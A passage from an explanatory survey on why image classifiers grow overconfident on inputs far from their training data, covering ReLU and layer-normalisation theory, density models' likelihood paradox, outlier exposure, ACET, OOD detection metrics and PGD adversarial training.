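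The proof is short. As α grows, the point αx travels along a ray from the origin through x. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. The rows differ, so apart from ties one class, k*, has the largest v_k · x. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of that class's logit gives

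$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k^*} e^{-\left[\alpha (v_{k^*} - v_r) \cdot x + a_{k^*} - a_r\right]}}$$

Each bracket grows in proportion to α, so the constants stop mattering, every exponential shrinks to zero, and the probability approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the leading logit is ahead by 0.5α. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5α)), which is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Confidence rises because the input's values get larger, even though the input looks no more like the winning class.

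The condition about identical rows is weak. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the network's output is constant. They also note that the usual ways of adjusting confidence after training do not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the logits by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. In the two-class example, dividing by 10 means that confidence reaches 99.3% at α = 100 instead of α = 10.

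Other measures of uncertainty have a similar weakness. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) let a single coordinate grow while the others stayed fixed, as when one value in a patient's record is extreme. They proved that, under mild conditions, the network's uncertainty settles at a fixed level. The same holds for the average prediction of several networks and for measures of how much those networks disagree. The level need not be zero, but once uncertainty stops changing with distance, it cannot show that an input has moved further from the training data.

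### A classifier without the problem

Radial basis function (RBF) networks, by contrast, have low confidence far from the training data. An RBF network stores a set of reference points, and each point contributes to the logits in proportion to e^(−γd²), where d is its distance from the input and γ is a positive constant. As the input moves away from all the reference points, the logits approach zero, and the softmax probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K.

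Hein and colleagues also proved what distance from the reference points is far enough for every class to get nearly the same probability. With ten classes, γ = 1, and a largest total difference of 100 between the weights of any two classes, an input 2.7 units from the nearest reference point gets a probability between 9% and 11% for every class.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a shallow RBF network on MNIST. It assigned no class a probability above 0.5 on any noise image. FGSM still made it mislabel 55.4% of test digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Confidence could fall that low because the network's outputs did not have to sum to one. But RBF units respond only near their reference points and generalise badly, and all the deeper versions Goodfellow and colleagues built that resisted attack had high training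 error. The theorem about RBF networks therefore shows that low confidence far from the data is possible, but it does not provide a practical replacement for existing networks.

### Images have a maximum brightness

The theorem about ReLU networks lets the scaling factor α grow without limit, but the pixel values of an image must stay between 0 and 1. Multiplying a photograph's pixel values by 10 would push most of them past the maximum, and a photograph that already contains a fully bright pixel cannot be scaled up. The theorem gives no value of α at which confidence becomes high, so for a particular network that value could put the input far outside the range of possible images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not apply directly to images.

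They therefore took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and increased α until the network was 99.9% confident. Then they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values and counted how many images still received more than 95% confidence. They used networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes).

| Training data | Median scale needed for 99.9% confidence | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
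| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images are valid inputs, so the failure occurs inside the cube. But clipping moves an image off the ray the proof covers. At a scale of 8.1, any value above 0.12 ends up at the maximum, so almost nine tenths of a typical clipped CIFAR-10 image is at full brightness, with darker specks. The experiment is good evidence that these networks are overconfident on very bright, speckled images, but it does not show that the theorem explains this overconfidence.

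Hein and colleagues used ACET to train networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise. This raised the median scale for CIFAR-10 to 45.3, but confidence still rose, as the theorem requires.

### Layer normalisation and other activations

The proof does not apply to many current networks, including vision transformers, because they use layer normalisation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can approach 1 along a ray only if the leading logit's margin over every other logit grows to infinity. Layer normalisation prevents that growth. For each input separately, it takes the numbers inside a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all those numbers by ten leaves the result unchanged. The later layers therefore receive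 numbers of limited size however large the input is, which limits the logits too.

Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks such as ResNets, gives no such protection. After training, it shifts and scales its input by constants saved from the training data, so a larger input still produces a larger output.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied the same effect in networks that predict a number instead of a class. They used a theory that treats each layer as infinitely wide, so that the result of training can be calculated. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected prediction is bounded for every finite training set. They also fitted small real networks, with two layers of 128 units, to a sine wave, a line and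 a parabola. Outside the training range, the ordinary networks' predictions continued the last local trend in a straight line, while predictions from those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

The bounded result extends to almost all popular activation functions, including GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. The proof by Hein and colleagues does not cover GELU because it requires the network to be exactly piecewise linear. But GELU approaches ReLU for large inputs, so a GELU network without normalisation would probably behave much like a ReLU network far from the data.

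Bounded logits can still be large. With two classes, the top logit needs a lead of only about 7 for 99.9% confidence, and with 1,000 classes a lead of about 14 is enough even if all the other logits are equal. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that low training error alone does not limit the size of the bound. For any chosen output size, some network with layer normalisation reaches it while fitting the training data as well as possible, so any limit has to come from the way training chooses the weights.

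In the searches described earlier, Gupta, Adami and Dolson reached a median confidence above 99% on ViT-B/16 with both static and nearly black images, even though the model contains layer normalisation. The limiting behaviour in the theorem therefore cannot explain those results. High confidence inside the cube needs another explanation, and the linear account at least concerns that region.

For networks without layer normalisation, Rashid and colleagues propose adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's activations. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the activations, so the extra logit exceeds them when the activations are large enough. They prove that, along almost every ray, a ReLU network assigns all sufficiently distant inputs to the extra class. This guarantee also holds only in the limit, so for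 unfamiliar images closer to the training data, the method relies on training the extra class with example images from other sources.

### Modelling the label but not the image

Another explanation concerns the training objective. The cross-entropy loss depends only on p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the image x, and only at the training images. It does not depend on p(x), the probability of encountering the image. A classifier can therefore be perfect on its training distribution and give any output elsewhere.

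Nguyen and colleagues used this distinction to explain their fooling images. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a summary of this research, explains that a classifier divides all of image space into regions. The region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. An image deep inside the "starfish" region gets a confident label even if it is far from any photograph of a starfish. Later researchers have tried to measure how large these regions are.

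The natural remedy is to train a second model to estimate p(x) and refuse to label any image whose estimated p(x) is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Models that estimate p(x) are called generative because most of them can also produce new images.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already found one reason for doubt when they attacked a generative model that also classified MNIST digits. Its error rate was only 0.88% on unaltered digits, but FGSM raised it to 97.5%. However, the experiment covered only one model and measured its classification errors, not whether its estimate of p(x) could flag strange images.

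### House numbers that look likelier than the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the remedy itself. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is a reversible network that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size, and training pushes these vectors towards a simple Gaussian distribution. The density of the image then follows exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

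The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative log density divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN. Fewer bits mean higher density, so the model assigned much higher likelihood to house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to new photographs of the animals and vehicles it was trained on. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap of 1.07 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of about 2 to the power of 3,300. A filter that rejects images with low p(x) would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

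The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and with variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. It also happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on MNIST digits, and when it was trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Averaging five separately trained models changed almost nothing. The effect goes only one way, since Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images better scores than SVHN images. Images of a single flat colour scored best among the inputs tested, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

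Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of pixel values. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variation, so it "sits inside" CIFAR-10. Suppose a model has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every coordinate. The log-density of a value t is then −t²/2 plus a constant. On average, t² is 1 for the training data and 0.25 for data with half the spread, so the unfamiliar data have a log-density that is higher by 0.375 per coordinate, or 1,152 over 3,072 coordinates. The density is highest at the centre, but a random draw almost always lands about 55 units away from it. In high dimensions, an image can therefore have a very high density without being at all typical of the training data.

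"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" derives an approximate formula for a version of Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image. The formula predicts a higher density for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the model's weights. Greying images, which reduces their variance, raised the density as the formula predicted. The paper calls the approximation crude.

An experiment in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) suggests that the variance explanation is too crude. Lu and colleagues added a trace of random noise to the SVHN images. This raised the variance of the pixel values only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, so if the variance explanation were right, the SVHN images should still have had the higher density. Instead, their density fell below that of CIFAR-10. The experiment used standard Glow, not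 the version for which Nalisnick and colleagues derived their formula, but they had also offered variance as an explanation for standard Glow, and this result contradicts it.

Lu and colleagues propose a broader pattern in which trained networks give higher densities to simpler images, even within one test set. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density and compared this order with how well each image compresses as a JPEG file. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.90 for a version of PixelCNN and 0.76 for a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. They then trained Glow on a single image, the most complex one by Glow's own ranking, and it still ordered the test images much as the fully trained Glow had, with agreement above 0.8. For PixelCNN, the agreement in this single-image test was only 0.13. DINOv2, a model trained without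 labels, showed little of the pattern on CIFAR-10 but did show it on larger ImageNet photographs. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why the pattern arises.

If density models generally assign higher density to simpler images, a density threshold would probably catch fooling images that look like static, because static is complex. It would probably miss a nearly black image with a few coloured dots, which is very simple.

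### Repairs to the density estimate

Researchers have tried for years to correct the scores, with methods that include ratios of two likelihoods and corrections for image complexity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several of these methods and still treats the "likelihood paradox" as a limit on the whole approach. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found the paradox again in Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Lu and colleagues applied a JPEG-based correction to Glow and found that the corrected ranking still followed image simplicity almost perfectly (0.96). Such a correction can move the boundary between two particular datasets without removing the preference for simple images.

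Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a stored bank of familiar examples and perturbs it more strongly the less similar it is. This lowers the density of unfamiliar images, so familiar images correctly receive higher densities. The method still works when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that it relies mostly on the comparison with the stored examples and little on what the flow has learned about images.

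A cruder model of p(x) turns out to be more useful for guarantees. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combined an ordinary ReLU classifier with two mixtures of 100 Gaussians each, one fitted to the training images and the other to a large collection of miscellaneous pictures. With M classes and equal weight on both sources, the final probability of class y is

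$$\hat{p}(y|x) = \frac{\hat{p}(y|x,\mathrm{in})\,\hat{p}(x|\mathrm{in}) + \frac{1}{M}\,\hat{p}(x|\mathrm{out})}{\hat{p}(x|\mathrm{in}) + \hat{p}(x|\mathrm{out})}$$

Suppose a classifier with ten classes alone gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. If both mixtures assign the image the same density, the final probability is 0.545. If the miscellaneous mixture assigns a density 100 times higher, the final probability is 0.109, close to the 0.1 of an even split. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't either.

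If the miscellaneous mixture has the wider Gaussians, it falls off more slowly far from the data, and every class's probability approaches 1/M. Unlike the theorems about rays, this method also gives guarantees inside the cube of real images. Meinke and Hein certified neighbourhoods around individual noise images in which no class gets a probability above 1.1/M, or 11% for ten classes. When they searched the same neighbourhoods for images that would fool other detection methods, each of those methods failed on at least one dataset.

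However, a hundred Gaussians only roughly describe where photographs lie. An unfamiliar image that is close to the training data by their measure of distance still receives nearly as much confidence as the ordinary classifier gave it.

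## Training networks to be unsure about fooling images and noise

Ordinary training never shows a network images outside its classes, so the obvious fix is to add such images to the training set, with a target output that means "none of these". Researchers have tried this with evolved patterns, noise and miscellaneous photographs, and the results depend heavily on which images they add.

### A class for fooling images

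To try to make networks harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added the CPPN images from their evolutionary search to the training set under a new label, "fooling image", and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They then ran the search again to see whether it could still find images that the second network would confidently assign to one of the original classes.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a second MNIST network with an extra class for fooling images, but newly evolved images still fooled it. The class started with 6,000 images, about as many as each digit has, and the network's median confidence on the new images was 97.4%. They added 1,000 of these images to the class, trained a third network, and continued in this way to a fifteenth. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the median confidence on the newest ones was 99.15%. The median fell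 to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but each time it was back above 97% for the next one.

The networks learned what they were trained to do. The fifteenth network mislabelled only 0.79% of a validation set that included fooling images from earlier rounds, but the search could always find other fooling images that the network had not seen.

Retraining worked better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and the median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining without over-representing the fooling class did not prevent fooling. On MNIST, over-representing the class made no difference.

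Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To see what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed CPPN images by hand. The network put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, although it had never seen CPPN images like these. The researchers conclude that it had learned features common to CPPN images in general, which helps to explain why the search became harder.

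But the Picbreeder images were recognisable. The network had apparently learned to detect a drawing style, because a network that detected the absence of any object should not have flagged recognisable images. The 11.7% comes from a search that used the same style, so there is little reason to expect a similar figure for static or for images made by gradient ascent. It also comes from a single round of retraining, and the MNIST experiment would have looked like progress too if it had stopped at the fourth network.

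### Noise, and the worst noise nearby

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data, kept the original classes and trained for even probabilities on noise. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

$$A + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(Z)\big], \qquad C(z)=\max_k \log p_k(z)$$

The first term, A, is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled images. In the second term, Z is a random noise image and C is the logarithm of the network's confidence on it. With ten classes, C is 0 at full confidence and falls to its minimum of −2.30 when the network gives each class a probability of 0.1. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so half of each training batch was noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast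 to the full range.

No training run can sample all possible noise, and a network might give low confidence on every noise image it has seen but high confidence on images close by. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore looks for the worst image near each noise image and trains on that instead:

$$A + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le\epsilon} C(u)\Big]$$

The budget ε was 0.3, so each pixel value could change by up to about 76 of the 255 steps. The maximum confidence within this budget can't be computed exactly, so ACET approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small gradient steps that raise the confidence, and moves any pixel value that leaves the budget back inside it. ACET is in effect adversarial training, applied to noise instead of photographs and to confidence instead of labels.

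For the test on adversarially altered noise, they gave the attack 200 steps, compared with 40 in training. These are the mean confidences of three networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Plain training | CEDA | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarially altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
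| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA brought confidence on noise down to the lowest possible value, yet a search near the same kind of noise still found images with an average confidence of 0.985. Low confidence on a random sample therefore says very little about the images around it. ACET reduced this figure to 0.112 without any loss of accuracy. (Its test error was 8.44%, against 8.87% for the other two.)

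ACET did not teach the network to be unsure about unfamiliar things in general. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes that the network has no label for, and the CIFAR-100 row shows a mean confidence of 0.764 with both plain training and ACET. Being unsure about noise and being unsure about unlisted objects are evidently separate abilities.

This makes sense given the loss. The first term rewards high confidence on the trucks and automobiles of CIFAR-10, and a pickup truck, which is a CIFAR-100 class, shares most of their edges, colours and textures. The second term concerns only noise, so nothing in the loss trains the network to distinguish pickup trucks from the CIFAR-10 vehicles. Hein and colleagues also observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the training images. When they trained on house numbers instead, ACET cut the mean confidence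 on classroom photographs from 0.722 to 0.148.

A camera in ordinary use is much more likely to see an unlisted object than adversarially altered noise, so the row for unlisted objects, which didn't change, is the important one for most users. The noise rows matter more to someone who expects an attacker.

ACET lowered confidence even on some inputs not used in training. In the brightness test described earlier, the share of clipped noise images above 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN. Confidence on adversarial examples also fell, to 0.633, which Hein and colleagues had not fully expected because these images lie close to normal photographs. But an ordinary test image still had higher confidence than an adversarial example only about 51% of the time, so a confidence threshold could hardly separate the two.

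### How to score a detector

Mean confidence doesn't show whether a system could use confidence to refuse unfamiliar images, so researchers treat this as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detection problem. A detector scores each image, and the system flags the image as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector uses softmax confidence as the score and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity.

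The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags against the share of familiar images that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

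A system in use has to pick one threshold, and the false positive rate at 95% (FPR95) measures performance at a strict one. Researchers use the name for two different measures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, and report the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake. Rashid and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. Lower is better for both measures, but their values are not comparable.

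Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar images are, so both can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of those while flagging 9.5% of the familiar ones, which would be a good result on CIFAR-10. Out of 100,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also raises about 9,500 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

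### Photographs of other things

Hendrycks and colleagues used real images as the examples of "none of these", a method they call outlier exposure. They took a trained network and fine-tuned it for ten more passes through the training data with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{in}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{out}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

where x' is an outlier image and λ is 0.5. The second term is the cross-entropy between an even split over the K classes and the network's output. With ten classes, it is 2.30 if the output is even. If the network gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest equally, the term rises to 6.12.

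For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Averaged over eight kinds of unfamiliar image, AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate barely changed, from 5.16% to 5.27%. The averages hide large differences, however. These are some of the individual AUROC figures, in per cent (Places365 is a dataset of photographs of 365 types of scene):

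| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 94.7 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 64.7 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 |
| Places365 | 69 other types of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of CIFAR-100 photographs, which ACET could not do. But it hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network detect CIFAR-10 photographs, or a scene classifier detect new types of scene.

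The CIFAR-10 success also needs a caveat, because the network may have been trained on pictures of the same kinds of objects as the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves from the outlier collection, but it presumably still contained other pictures of such objects.

The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the network "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. This fits the results for CEDA and for the fooling-image class on MNIST. More varied outliers helped, up to a point. The researchers exposed a CIFAR-10 network to classes from CIFAR-100 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that does take the rarity of unfamiliar images into account. It was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1%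 with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, as 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as the whole collection.

Outlier exposure also improved PixelCNN++, one of the density models that assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to the photographs they trained on. Its AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 15.8%, far worse than guessing, to 75.8%. The model now usually assigns higher likelihood to the photographs, but 75.8% is still a poor score for a task as easy as separating house numbers from animals and vehicles.

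### Guarantees around noise and far from the data

Hendrycks and colleagues tested on fixed sets of images. Meinke and Hein used a harsher test to compare outlier exposure with ACET and their own certified model. They took 200 images of uniform noise and searched a neighbourhood of each for the image the network classified with the highest confidence. An attack succeeded if this confidence exceeded the network's median confidence on real test images.

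The CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure separated ordinary uniform noise from test images with an AUROC of 98.8%. After the search, the AUROC was 0.0% and every attack had succeeded. No attack succeeded against ACET on CIFAR-10, although 3.5% did on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure did better than ACET on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, where the CIFAR-10 networks reached an AUROC of 95.3% with outlier exposure, 86.9% with ACET and 87.3% with plain training. Meinke and Hein trained ACET for this comparison with the same web pictures as outlier exposure, so the type of outlier image can't be the whole reason ACET does so little for unfamiliar photographs.

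Their certified model, which combines a classifier with one mixture of Gaussians for familiar images and another for miscellaneous ones, did well on both tests. It reached 94.2% on the CIFAR-100 photographs, and around the noise images it needed no attack to establish its result. For M classes and equal weight on both mixtures, the probability of any class within distance R of an image x₀ satisfies

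$$\hat{p}(y|x)\;\le\;\frac{b+1/M}{b+1}$$

Here b is an upper limit on the density of the familiar mixture in that neighbourhood, divided by a lower limit on the density of the miscellaneous one. Both limits are easy to calculate because a Gaussian's density depends only on the distance to its centre. They are calculated by pessimistically assuming that the image is R closer to every familiar centre and R further from every miscellaneous one. To keep all ten classes below 11%, b must be at most about 1/89. Meinke and Hein increased R until b reached this value, which gave the largest neighbourhood they could certify around each noise image.

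The guarantee is real but covers only places where the miscellaneous mixture is much denser. For the CIFAR-100 network, AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs was 80.2%, not much above the 78.6% of plain training. (Outlier exposure got 81.6%.)

PreLoad, a 2023 method by Rashid and colleagues, adds a class whose logit grows with the squares of the last layer's activations. It provides a different kind of guarantee, which covers inputs infinitely far from the training data. They tested it on random noise multiplied by 10,000. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, PreLoad accepted none of this noise for any of the five datasets, while the CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure accepted all of it. With an ordinary extra class that lacked the squares, results varied erratically from one training run to the next.

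No image file can hold such inputs, so the results on valid images matter more here. Rashid and colleagues averaged over six test sets, two of them noise, and measured the share of unfamiliar images that got through:

| Network trained on | Plain training | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

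The squares make no clear difference on these images. The benefit seems to come from having an extra class at all and training it on 300,000 varied pictures. Rashid and colleagues tested only on fixed datasets and noise, so their results don't show whether the extra class would work against a new search for fooling images. The "fooling image" class on MNIST also did well on the fooling images it already had, but it failed when a new search began.

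### Near and far inputs in 2026

Researchers now divide unfamiliar images into near and far. In OpenOOD, the standard collection of benchmarks, CIFAR-100 counts as near to CIFAR-10 because it shows similar kinds of objects. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet has so many classes that similarity is hard to define, so OpenOOD sorts its ImageNet test sets by how hard they are for detectors. By that rule, iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, is far, but *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists it as near. Readers therefore need to know which datasets were used to interpret a claim that a detector handles "far" inputs.

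*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. All the detectors were post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished network and need no outlier training. The eight test sets were near, far, extreme (such as MNIST digits) or synthetic (such as simulated sensor failures).

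Near images were the hardest, and all the detectors struggled with them. The category of the test images explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. The pairing of detector and training method was second, at 21%. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near images, the pairing's share rose to 33%. No detector was best everywhere, and several of the top-ranked ones had their best or nearly their best results on the network trained with the original recipe, which is probably the one their designers had used.

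In the study, softmax confidence ranked low on average, partly because low confidence largely marks images that are hard to classify, whether or not they are unfamiliar. It separated unfamiliar images from test photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from those the classifier mislabelled with an AUROC of only 67.7%. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both cases.

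Higher classification accuracy did not reliably improve the detection of unfamiliar images. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training recipe. Above that level it fell slightly, though the correlation was very weak (−0.08). Most of the networks below 76.2% had been adversarially trained, which had lowered their accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to newer recipes, such as those that blend training images, which bring the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images closer. They studied one architecture in depth, and a preliminary check on vision transformers agreed with their main findings.

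Some newer methods use words to represent unfamiliar images. For inputs far from the training data, *Vision Also You Need* (2026) has GPT-4 write an initial list of category names and LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, propose names for possible outliers. The method then picks the name least similar to the main category. This should suit such inputs, but a pickup truck among trucks calls for the most similar name instead.

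Moving a detector to another field also takes extra work. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), which includes medical images in its tests, notes that developers tuned most detectors on CIFAR and ImageNet. It therefore retunes the adjustable ones for every benchmark, using validation sets that contain unfamiliar images. To do the same, a hospital or factory would first have to guess which kinds of unfamiliar images it will encounter and collect examples of them.

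## Adversarial training measured on its own test distribution

Adversarial training is usually applied to labelled photographs, though ACET in effect applied it to noise. It looks for the altered version of each training image that the network gets most wrong, and trains the network to give it the original label. Most published results come from the setting that suits the method best, where the test images come from the same source as the training images and the attacks use the same norm and budget as in training. Results are more mixed on images from a shifted distribution and on attacks not used in training.

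### A minimum of a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the cross-entropy loss, and the average runs over labelled images. The inner maximum is an attack that hold the weights fixed and finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which is ordinary training when ε = 0. A network with a loss near zero on this objective would classify almost every image correctly under every allowed change, however an attacker found it. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training must approximate it.

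Goodfellow and colleagues had used the cheapest approximation, a single step of their fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They gave equal weight to each original image and its altered copy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} J(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big)$$

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Control networks trained on images with one of two types of random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM. Because random changes mostly cancel out, a network can be accurate on noisy images without becoming more resistant to an aligned change.

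A linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, shows what the training does to the weights. Its margin, the amount by which the correct class leads, is y(w · x + b). The worst change within the budget reduces this to

$$y(w \cdot x + b) - \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight therefore costs the classifier ε times its size, whether or not its pixel is informative. Suppose a pixel is on average 10 steps brighter (out of 255) in one class than in the other, which puts each class 5 steps from the midpoint. On unaltered images this is weak but useful evidence. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps can move the pixel past the midpoint and turn it into evidence for the wrong class, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Dropping many such pixels makes the classifier harder to fool and also somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

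### One training step

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack that ACET later borrowed. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. One update of the weights goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random offset within the budget to every pixel value.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Raise the value by 2 if the gradient is positive and lower it by 2 if it is negative.
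3. Move any value that is now more than 8 from its original back to the edge of the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven rounds.
5. Calculate the loss on the final images, with the original labels, and change the weights to lower it.

For example, a red value of 120 might start at 123 after the random offset. If its gradient is positive in the first four rounds, it goes to 125, 127, 128 and 128, because the budget allows nothing above 128. If the gradient is then negative twice and positive once, the value goes to 126, 124 and back to 126. The image's other 3,071 values change at the same time. If these changes lower the network's probability for the correct label, "cat", from 0.90 to 0.30, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.20. Ordinary training would hardly change the weights for this image, but adversarial training would change them much more because it uses the altered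 version.

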